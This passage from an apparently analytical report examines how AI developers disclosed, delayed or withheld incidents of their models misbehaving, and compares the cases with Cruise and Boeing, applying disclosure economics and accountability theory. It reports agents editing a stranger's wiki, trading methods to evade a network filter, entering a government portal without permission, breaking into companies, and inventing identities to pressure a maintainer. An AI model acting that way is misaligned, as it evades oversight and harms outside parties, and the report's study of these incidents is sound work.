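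The server records suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the agents earlier than "weeks" before September. A visitor on the company's network read the site on June 21, and the edits stopped a day later. If that visitor recognised the agents and had them shut down, OpenAI knew for 75 days before the story broke. The timing doesn't prove this, because the edits could have stopped when a training run ended on schedule. The records also don't show whether the visitor told anyone senior. The agents were able to post again on July 1, so whatever happened in June had not closed the route they used.

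Before publication, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see. The spokesperson also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. The next day OpenAI explained more fully that it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend) as a research question to write up in papers and system cards. The Hugging Face breach went through the security team's incident process because it compromised two companies' systems, whereas the wiki looked to OpenAI like another example of behaviour it had already documented.

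Reuters asked OpenAI what it had known and why it had waited until after the story to speak. OpenAI did not immediately reply (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026).

OpenAI's "research" label described the incident mildly, even if the people who chose it believed it was accurate. The company's agents had changed a stranger's website and kept doing so while its moderator tried to stop them, and their posts included methods for defeating the company's network filter. An overseer would have wanted that information whichever department received it. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, argues that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld specific incidents. For example, the company told readers that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight, but not that its agents had spent weeks exchanging evasion methods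 on a public site.

Willison doubts that there was a cover-up, since hiding something makes little sense when the evidence is on dozens of public websites. That is evidence against an elaborate plan to deceive, but weaker evidence against a decision to say nothing and hope no one noticed, because for three months the only outsider known to have noticed was a moderator who thought the posts were spam. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not disclose the episode publicly.

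### OpenAI's August reply to Congress

Members of Congress had asked OpenAI about such episodes before the story broke. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and 28 colleagues sent the company 23 questions (Casar, 2026). They asked how often in the past year an agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected party or the public. They also asked whether its agents had affected other companies in ways similar to the Hugging Face breach.

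OpenAI answered on August 31, a week after the deadline. It referred the lawmakers to its blog post, a conference presentation, the outside researchers' assessments and technical reports by the software companies Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar (2026) quotes a footnote about other incidents, which mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". He wrote that the reply did not describe these activities or give their number.

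The dates in the footnote fit both the wiki incident and the forbidden internet access that an internal team had seen around May 26, so the wording doesn't show whether OpenAI meant one episode or both. If Reuters' sources are right about the timing, officials already knew about the wiki when the company sent this reply. A member of Congress reading the footnote would have learned that something had happened in the spring, but not that agents had taken over someone else's website.

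The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI did not send the logs that Casar had asked it to publish. OpenAI could justify withholding the logs if they reveal unfixed security holes, but this would not justify silence about the number of incidents, which would be of little use to an attacker.

The August letter also asked whether anyone, inside or outside the company, had warned OpenAI that it was at risk of an incident like the Hugging Face breach. On October 29 Casar and other House Democrats, 20 in all, wrote that two employees had given executives such a warning about monitoring months before the breach. The executives had replied that tests needed to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports, they complained that the August 31 reply had not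 mentioned the warnings. (The letter was mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.)

If the Times is right, leaving out the warnings is more serious than the vague footnote, because the lawmakers had asked directly about warnings and executives had heard the warnings in person. The people who drafted the reply may not have known about them, but a company can be expected to ask its executives before answering a question from Congress.

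Whether the reply was concealment in the strict sense depends on what information OpenAI owed Congress. A committee can subpoena a company, but individual members can only ask it for information. On the evidence so far, OpenAI gave the members an incomplete answer. They had a strong interest in the facts, but their legal right to them was doubtful.

The European Commission may have been better informed than Congress. On September 7 it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when, according to Nolan. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The filing date would help answer his question. If OpenAI filed the report in August, it told a regulator while it gave Congress a footnote. If it filed after September 4, that would suggest the press had prompted the report.

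CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a Senate subcommittee, wrote to Altman on September 9 that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" of the Hugging Face incident. By then Reuters had found that agents used more than 10 other websites for unauthorised communication. In a separate letter, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal demanded a list of every escape. Blumenthal (2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee, cited in Time magazine, as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark fits what came out later, but it is one anonymous person's impression and gives no dates.

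On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of misalignment and a set of rules for future disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card. The earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025, nearly a year before OpenAI published the reports, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. One of the six cases involved models that used a software repository as a message board.

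Under the new rules, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams assess it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, which include those where it may have to notify an outside party. An episode like the wiki could easily count as complex because it involved a stranger's website. OpenAI would then have a record of the episode but no deadline for disclosing it to anyone outside the company.

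The public record therefore indicates that OpenAI gave the wiki episode a mild label, delayed disclosing it by at least some weeks, and gave Congress an incomplete answer. It is less certain whether OpenAI also withheld the facts from an overseer with a clear right to them. No published account establishes what the board's safety committee or White House officials knew. OpenAI was previewing its most powerful model to those officials that summer, according to press reports cited in the August letter. If they were weighing the release of a new model while OpenAI kept the wiki from them, the delay would have affected a decision, and the case for calling it concealment would be much stronger.

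### The Australian Medicare portal, 2026

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, an Australian government site that holds aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the access on September 24 after a phone call with Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026).

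OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the agent's access. For more than half of that time OpenAI did not know about the access, which is a failure of monitoring. The company found out in August and gave notice between 10 and 40 days later, depending on the date of discovery. Ten days might be reasonable for confirming that one agent among thousands had reached a particular server and working out who to call. Forty days would be hard to defend, because the people who ran the portal needed to find out how the agent had got in and whether it had changed anything.

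The public did not find out for another 14 days. The Australian government knew throughout that time, so either it or OpenAI could have made the announcement.

OpenAI answered that "our models took actions we did not intend", which explains the access but not the timing. A large search was under way, and Altman later described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet in training and tests. That could account for some of the delay, but OpenAI had said on September 5 that it was still notifying affected parties, and it took another five days to reach a national government.

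OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August and replied to Congress on August 31, so it may well have known about the access when it wrote the footnote about "May and June". One of the questions covered any system that an agent had entered without permission, which would clearly have included a government portal.

Australia was more a victim than an overseer in this case. The evidence suggests that it was warned late, but does not establish that anyone withheld the information to keep it from acting.

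Other governments heard about suspicious agents from outsiders. On September 28, Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, told Canada about failed attempts on May 28 and June 9 to hack the website of the country's national library and archives. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings. A developer cannot disclose or conceal an attack that it has not traced to its own agents, so disclosure also depends on the quality of its logs.

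### Google's Gemini tests, 2026

On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case. In the other two, it found passwords and other credentials in a public repository. Google disclosed the break-ins after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to the Associated Press. The AP account does not include the date Google learned of the break-ins or an explanation for the timing of the disclosure.

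Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers, ran the test. Its other customers had already disclosed incidents. Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations, OpenAI disclosed an incident in an Irregular test on August 4, and Meta followed on August 5. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed. From early August, any developer that had used Irregular therefore had good reason to review its own tests. Such a review can be long; Anthropic's covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents.

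Public information does not show whether Google searched for the break-ins or when it found them. If it searched in August and found them, it said nothing in public for up to six weeks, and seems to have spoken only because the Journal asked questions. If it found them in September, the Journal may have asked while Google was preparing its own announcement. If it never searched, despite what its competitors had published, that would be negligence, or wilful blindness if someone was almost certain of what a search would find.

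At least 110 days passed between the test and Google's confirmation, but without a date of discovery, the length of any delay is unclear. It is also unclear whether the three companies were warned privately. If Google told them in May, keeping the matter from the public could have been ordinary confidentiality that also protected the victims. If they first heard of it in September, Google or Irregular left them with known weaknesses in their systems all summer. The evidence shows at most a delay and does not establish concealment.

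### Anthropic's reports of October 2026

In October Anthropic published accounts of several incidents it had found in its own tests. In one, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of them. The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached the police.

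According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police department in early October, so the notice took between a day and two and a half weeks. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected it. Anthropic made the incident public on October 9, 83 days after the event, and OpenAI took almost exactly as long to notify Australia of the Medicare access. Anthropic probably gave notice faster after discovery, though the ranges overlap and both discovery dates come from the companies themselves.

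In a second incident, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. Hoefer does not say when the applications were discovered, so it is unknown how long Anthropic took to report them. The model filed again in August, which suggests that either nobody had noticed the earlier applications or a fix had not worked.

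Both mistakes were fairly harmless, so they were easy to admit. Anthropic's report of October 23 was more uncomfortable. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute that summer, its model Mythos 5 had invented fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware, and it continued even after Anthropic told it the people were real. Because a government body ran the test, the information could also have come from outside the company.

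Anthropic was less forthcoming when the questions came from outside the company. Representative Casar had also sent it a letter in August, and *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) quotes his follow-up. He wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including how many times in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its authorised container and whether Anthropic had disclosed those events to anyone. The October reports describe individual incidents in some detail, but without the total, an overseer can't tell what share of Anthropic's incidents they represent.

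The evidence on the false tip points to slow detection followed by fairly prompt notice, not concealment. The visa form case lacks the dates needed for a similar judgement, but Anthropic told the affected government without waiting for a journalist to ask. Its silence on Casar's count is an omission similar to OpenAI's, and it is again unclear whether individual members of Congress had a right to an answer.

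### The six cases compared

| Case | When the developer knew | When outsiders were informed | How it came out | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2, 2023 | Within hours | Video briefings on October 3 without a word on the dragging; full footage to the DMV on October 13, by the DMV's account | The DMV's suspension of permits on October 24 | Concealment by omission in the written report, which Cruise admitted was false |
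| OpenAI's board, to November 2023 | Disputed | Disputed | The board's statement, then directors' accounts and a deposition | False statement and omission alleged, neither established |
| German wiki, May 24 to July 2, 2026 | Weeks before September 4, according to unnamed sources; possibly June 21 | EU report on an unknown date; a vague footnote to Congress on August 31 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Mild label, delay and an incomplete answer; concealment from an overseer with a clear right not established |
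| Medicare portal, June 18, 2026 | August | September 10: 84 days after the event, 10 to 40 after discovery | Australia's prime minister, September 24 | Delay in warning the victim |
| Gemini tests, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown for the three companies | Google's confirmation on September 18, after a newspaper's inquiry | Possible delay; concealment not established |
| Anthropic's false tip (July 18) and visa forms (May and August), 2026 | Late September for the tip; unknown for the forms | Early October for the tip, between a day and two and a half weeks after discovery; unknown for the forms | Anthropic's own reports | Slow detection of the tip; no concealment shown in either incident |

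## Why developers and their staff stay silent

OpenAI acknowledged its agents' edits to the German wiki only after outsiders had published them, and Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked. Economists have a well-known argument that companies would rarely withhold information like this, because anyone who relies on a company's word can treat silence as bad news. The argument depends on conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

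### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose box holds 0 to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number, but he can stay silent. If he does, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

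Suppose each developer has a safety result for its model between 0 and 100, where higher is safer, and results are spread evenly over that range. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume 50 for every model, so any developer with a result above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the average among the silent ones is 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. The average then drops to 12.5, and this continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

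Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that unravelling cannot stop halfway. Suppose outsiders assumed that a silent developer's result was 20. Only developers with results of 20 or less would then stay silent. Their average would be below 20, so outsiders would have to lower their estimate. The same reasoning applies to any estimate above zero.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

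Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law compelling it adds nothing useful to a law against lying. He urged "extreme caution" about extending this conclusion to costly disclosure. The argument also requires that outsiders know the company has the information, can check what it says, and act on what they infer from its silence. Milgrom admits that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which an AI developer's overseers usually can't do.

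### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

A developer that publishes no result for a dangerous ability may be hiding a bad result, or it may not have finished the test. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. In the theory that became standard, which Smith sets out, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear to have none either.

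Keep the safety results evenly spread from 0 to 100, and let q be the probability that a developer has one. Outsiders know q but cannot tell which developers have results. Suppose that developers hide every result below some level t. Silence then has two possible sources. A share 1 − q of all developers have no result, and outsiders can only assume the average of 50 for them. A share q × t/100 are hiding a result, and those results average t/2. The outsiders' best estimate of a silent developer is the weighted average:

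estimate after silence = [50(1 − q) + (qt/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + qt/100]

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by hiding. If silence earned it more than t, developers with slightly better results would hide theirs too; if silence earned it less, it would publish. So the estimate has to equal t. Writing s for t/100 and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

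qs² + 2(1 − q)s − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution, turned back into points, is:

t = 100(√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Results it hides | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.8 | Below 31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | Below 18 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 | None | None | None |

When half of developers have results (q = 0.5), one with a score of 5 can stay silent and outsiders will treat it as a 41. At q = 0.95 they will treat it as an 18, and at q = 1 the unravelling argument applies in full. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives the same pattern in a more general model, with outsiders judging silence more harshly as q rises.

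An overseer can therefore reduce concealment without forcing anyone to publish. If a developer must run a test by a certain date, and everyone knows that it complies, outsiders can be nearly certain that it has a result (q approaches 1), so it can hide very little by staying silent. A secret duty, or one that developers often ignore, reduces concealment much less, because concealment in the model depends on what outsiders believe.

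Even at q = 0.99, the small remaining doubt about whether a developer has a result lets it hide any result below 9, and those are the results an overseer most needs. More testing can even increase the share of developers that hide a result, because more of them have one to hide. That share rises from about 21% at q = 0.5 to about 25% at q = 0.8, then falls to 17% at q = 0.95.

A developer can hide a bad test result by staying silent, because outsiders may suppose the test was inconclusive, just as they may suppose it was unfinished. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests occasionally fail to give a clear answer announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one. Developers who are required to test their systems should therefore also be required to report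 when a test is inconclusive.

When one developer discloses an incident, it can also make another developer's silence more likely to be exposed. After three developers disclosed incidents in tests by the contractor Irregular, this risk rose for Irregular's other customers, including Google, before Google had said anything.

### Results that are costly to publish or hard to check

Publishing a result can harm a developer even when everyone knows that the result exists. Smith's version of the model treats this harm as a fixed cost c, so a developer publishes only if its result exceeds the value outsiders place on its silence by more than c. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 2c. When c is 10 points, the developer hides any result below 20, and outsiders value its silence at 10. A developer with a result of exactly 20 gets 10 whether it publishes or not.

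Some of the harms that AI developers fear from disclosure are real. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a company's safeguards and how it stress-tests them could expose weaknesses to attackers, and that figures on how much computing power it devotes to internal AI research could prompt rivals to race. They also expect developers to be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding a document because it fears attackers or because it fears embarrassment. Fear of attackers does little to justify withholding the document from a regulator.

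Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that somebody can check. A buyer can check a diamond's weight, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is similarly uncheckable. An overseer can check "The model broke out of its sandbox in 3 of 100 runs", but only if they can see the logs or repeat the runs.

Grossman suggested warranties for qualities that are too costly to verify. A carmaker may be unable to prove how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers would distrust a carmaker that refused. A developer could similarly promise to compensate anyone its agents harm. That would help only if victims could trace the harm to the developer, which they may not be able to do. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, thought the agents' posts were spam.

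Sometimes the reader has too little time to take in everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. He can do this because he knows how many items there were. Someone reading a system card with 20 test results can make the same adjustment only if she knows whether the developer ran 20 tests or 200.

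In actual markets, buyers' suspicion of silence pushes only some sellers to disclose. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which sellers know more than buyers, cites research on nutrition labels. When labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food used them and makers of less healthy food often did not. Compulsory labels changed what people bought, which suggests that shoppers had not been assuming the worst about unlabelled food. AI developers' promises are similarly uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitments to share evaluation results and gave Anthropic 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. The lowest score was zero. Companies may not have shared exactly what they promised, but if suspicion of silence had its full effect, the low scorers would have had to match the high scorers' promises.

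An overseer with the power to refuse a release can treat a missing result as a failed test. Customers who have already built a business on a developer's model may suspect that a missing result was bad but have no other supplier to switch to.

### When the fine costs less than the delay

If outsiders' suspicions don't make silence costly enough, penalties might. A company that thinks only of money will hide a result when

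gain from hiding > chance of detection and punishment × penalty

Much of what a developer gains by staying silent comes from releasing its model on time. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who expected companies to release even models that can automate AI research most often cited financial pressure as the reason. Some thought that no developer could afford to hold a model back while competitors released theirs.

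Suppose a developer has annual sales of $20 billion and expects a new model to raise them by 9%. Reporting a bad test result would delay the release by a month and cost the developer $150 million in sales.

California's main law on frontier models is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer that fails to report an incident as required, or makes a statement that violates the law, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even if the developer were certain to be caught and to pay the maximum, the state would have to prove 150 violations for the penalties to match the $150 million cost of the delay. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would still have required 15 violations.

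The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines. Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine for intentional or negligent violations, including incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. For the developer in the example, the maximum is $600 million, so hiding the result pays only if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is below 25%.

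The 25% figure may be too high, because customers may buy a month later instead of not buying at all, and only part of any lost sales is lost profit. If the true loss from the delay were only $15 million, the European break-even chance would fall to 2.5%, though one violation in California would still be cheap. Rapid growth would raise the break-even chance, because the fine depends on last year's turnover. If the developer's sales had doubled since then, the month's delay would cost $300 million while the maximum fine stayed at $600 million, and the break-even chance would be 50%. The Commission must also keep a fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement, so a developer may expect less than the maximum.

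The chance of detection is harder to estimate than the fine. Outside researchers found the German wiki because the agents had written on public pages. A bad test result on an unreleased model leaves no public trace, so unless an inspector or an employee reveals it, the chance of detection may be close to zero. Raising the maximum fine would then achieve little, because the expected penalty would still be small.

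Besides fining a company, a regulator may suspend its permits, as California did with Cruise. In the example, the developer would lose about $1.7 billion if a regulator stopped all of its sales for a month, and a 9% chance of that loss would be enough to cancel the gain from hiding.

### Why employees keep quiet

People who know the facts can have personal incentives to stay silent, even when the company would do better by speaking. The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken studied this kind of silence in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They proposed that managers who fear negative feedback, and who believe that employees are self-interested and that management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and provide few ways for staff to raise problems. In their account, employees then come to share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous, which they called a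 climate of silence.

Their article was theoretical, but in a 2003 follow-up, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries. Of these, 34 recalled a time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. The sample was small, and people may explain their own silence in ways that flatter them, but the interviews support the idea that employees can think a problem is important and still not report it.

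James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that employees have unspoken rules about when speaking up is risky. These include not raising a problem without solid data or a solution, not going over the boss's head and not embarrassing the boss in front of others. The engineer in the invented incident, who left her suspicion out of the ticket, was following the rule about solid data. That rule suits routine software bugs but works badly for an AI agent's first attempt to escape, when the evidence is bound to be thin.

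Fear and futility call for different remedies. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) combined a meta-analysis with new survey data and found that speaking up was tied more closely to employees' sense that they could make a difference, while silence was tied more closely to whether they felt safe. A company that promises not to punish staff for speaking up may reduce their fear but still hear little if they expect managers to ignore them. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives answered warnings about monitoring by saying that tests had to move fast. If that is right, employees who heard of the answer had reason to think further warnings would be futile. None of these studies examined AI developers, though the mechanisms they describe are not specific to other industries.

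Developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares, which adds a financial motive for silence. An engineer with shares worth $2 million would lose $100,000 if news of an incident cut the company's value by 5%, and she would receive nothing for reporting it. She would lose this money only if the news became public, so her shares give her less reason to keep an incident from the safety team or a regulator. Her incentives also depend on when she can sell. If she must hold the shares for years, a cover-up that later destroys the company would cost her far more than an early admission. An executive who expects to sell next month can more easily leave that risk to others.

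Loyalty can keep people quiet even when nobody pays them to be. Someone who believes that her company is more careful than its rivals may fear that disclosure will give a less careful one the lead. The belief may be sincere and even correct, but it can justify withholding almost any bad result, and staff at several competing developers can hold it at once. Cruise's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators was a cruder form of the same loyalty. Silence is also easier when many people know about a problem. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and each could assume that someone else would make sure the officials understood.

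Lawyers often advise a company to say no more than it must, because an early statement may prove wrong and a plaintiff can quote an admission in court. This is sound protection against lawsuits, but it gives little weight to what an overseer needs. But Grossman observed that when buyers can sue over an undisclosed fact and search the seller's records, sellers disclose enormous amounts, some of it irrelevant, which makes the important facts hard to find. A precise duty to disclose lets the lawyer tell her client clearly that silence would break the law.

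Confidentiality agreements and the risk of retaliation can further discourage employees from speaking up. An employee who reports an incident may bear most of the harm alone, even though the report mainly benefits strangers.

### When candour pays

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, because he wanted to make the case for hiding bad news as strong as possible. Most developers expect to seek approval, customers and recruits for years, and a reputation for honesty helps them win all three. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises Klein and Leffler's earlier model, in which sellers keep quality high because cheating would cost them profitable future sales. A developer that reports bad results may likewise be protecting its future business.

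In the deterrence condition, this adds the value of lost trust to the penalty. If the developer that would lose $150 million from a month's delay has a 10% chance of being caught, then being caught must cost it $1.5 billion to deter it. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so the lost trust would have to be worth the other $900 million. That is plausible if the company's customers can switch to a rival within weeks, but much less so if they are locked in.

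Concern for reputation discourages a company from hiding problems only if the truth is likely to come out while the company still cares about its standing. A developer that fears running out of money before its next release, or that believes the next model will decide who dominates the market, may value this month's sales more than years of trust. An executive who plans to leave within the year may make the same choice even if the company has a long future.

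Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Smith cites research finding that managers issue forecasts of poor earnings more often than standard models can explain, and suggests reputation and fear of lawsuits as reasons. Anthropic's report to the US government that its model had submitted visa forms might be an AI example, although the government could have found the forms in its own records.

Outsiders also read a company's silence more favourably when it has a reputation for candour. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) models managers who apply Dye's cut-off only some of the time, while investors know how often they do so. Suppose q is 0.8 and a developer publishes whatever it has half the time and hides its low results the other half. Outsiders then value its silence at about 37, compared with 31 for a developer that always hides low results. The more candid developer therefore gains more from each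 result it hides. If an overseer relaxes because a company has been open, the company has more to gain from hiding its next bad result. Overseers should therefore keep checking companies they trust, even when those companies publish nothing.

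## Accountability when operators were not told the system's condition

A fine deters a company from hiding a result only if someone can later establish who knew the result and who withheld it. Concealment makes this harder and can leave the blame with an operator who never had the facts.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely offering information. They can include a ruined reputation or a veto over the actor's next decision, as well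 as fines.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A developer that publishes a system card informs the public, but no particular body has to examine the card and demand answers.

Concealment undermines this relationship at the first step and at every step after it. Suppose the company knowingly reports the invented agent's escape past the firewall as a network fault. The company appears to have explained itself, and the regulator doesn't ask how the agent escaped because she doesn't know an agent was involved. She judges the company by the standard for network faults, and it passes. If the agent later breaks into a hospital, she has to start again, perhaps after the engineer has left and the company has deleted its logs. The easiest person to question is then the hospital administrator who gave the agent access.

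The result is an accountability gap, in which harm or risk occurs but no forum can make anyone explain it and bear the consequences. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a related "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the makers of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do, so holding them responsible seems unfair. A developer might make this argument about an agent's first escape, but it fails once staff have seen the behaviour and kept it from the people running the system.

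### When each employee knows only part

A company knows things only through its people, so to prove that it knowingly misled a regulator, a prosecutor usually looks for one person who knew the truth and made or approved the false statement. If an engineer knows the truth but an uninformed colleague writes the filing, nobody fits that description.

American courts have disagreed about whether to combine what individual employees knew when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, since companies divide their work into small parts. In *United States v. Science Applications International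 Corp.* (2010), another appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge into proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

Adding up what individual employees know makes sense for a reporting duty, because the company owes that duty and decides how its staff share information. It works badly for fraud, because ten employees who each know one harmless fact do not together intend to deceive anyone. A prosecutor who can prove only scattered knowledge may therefore be able to show that the company should have reported something, but not that anyone hid it.

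### What Boeing's pilots did not know

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

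*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs how Boeing left the flight-control software MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company remove MCAS from the manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed. Boeing did not tell most MAX pilots about the software, and the pilots' unions at American Airlines and Southwest Airlines say that their members learned of it only after a MAX crashed in 2018.

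Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a minor update. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

Pilots were also supposed to get an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

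### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing expected that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar fault called runaway stabiliser and deal with it within four seconds, as FAA guidance assumed. An international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies that supported the guidance.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption from the beginning. In November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about simulator tests of such a failure. One pilot, helped by teamwork, had reacted in about four seconds. Another had taken more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures expected to kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. Two pilots are far too few to show how often crews would react slowly, but the tests did show that not every crew would react quickly. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would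 not recognise the failure in time, and therefore rate it as catastrophic.

Boeing kept the four-second assumption. The assumption helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. A catastrophic rating would have made the use of a single sensor hard to defend, because under FAA guidance the failure of one component should never lead to a catastrophe.

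Boeing engineers repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the people who prepared, reviewed or received them were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of having shared the documents. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, CBS News reported.

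On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia counteracted MCAS and regained control of the aircraft by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but did not record that the crew had used the switches that cut the power. Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

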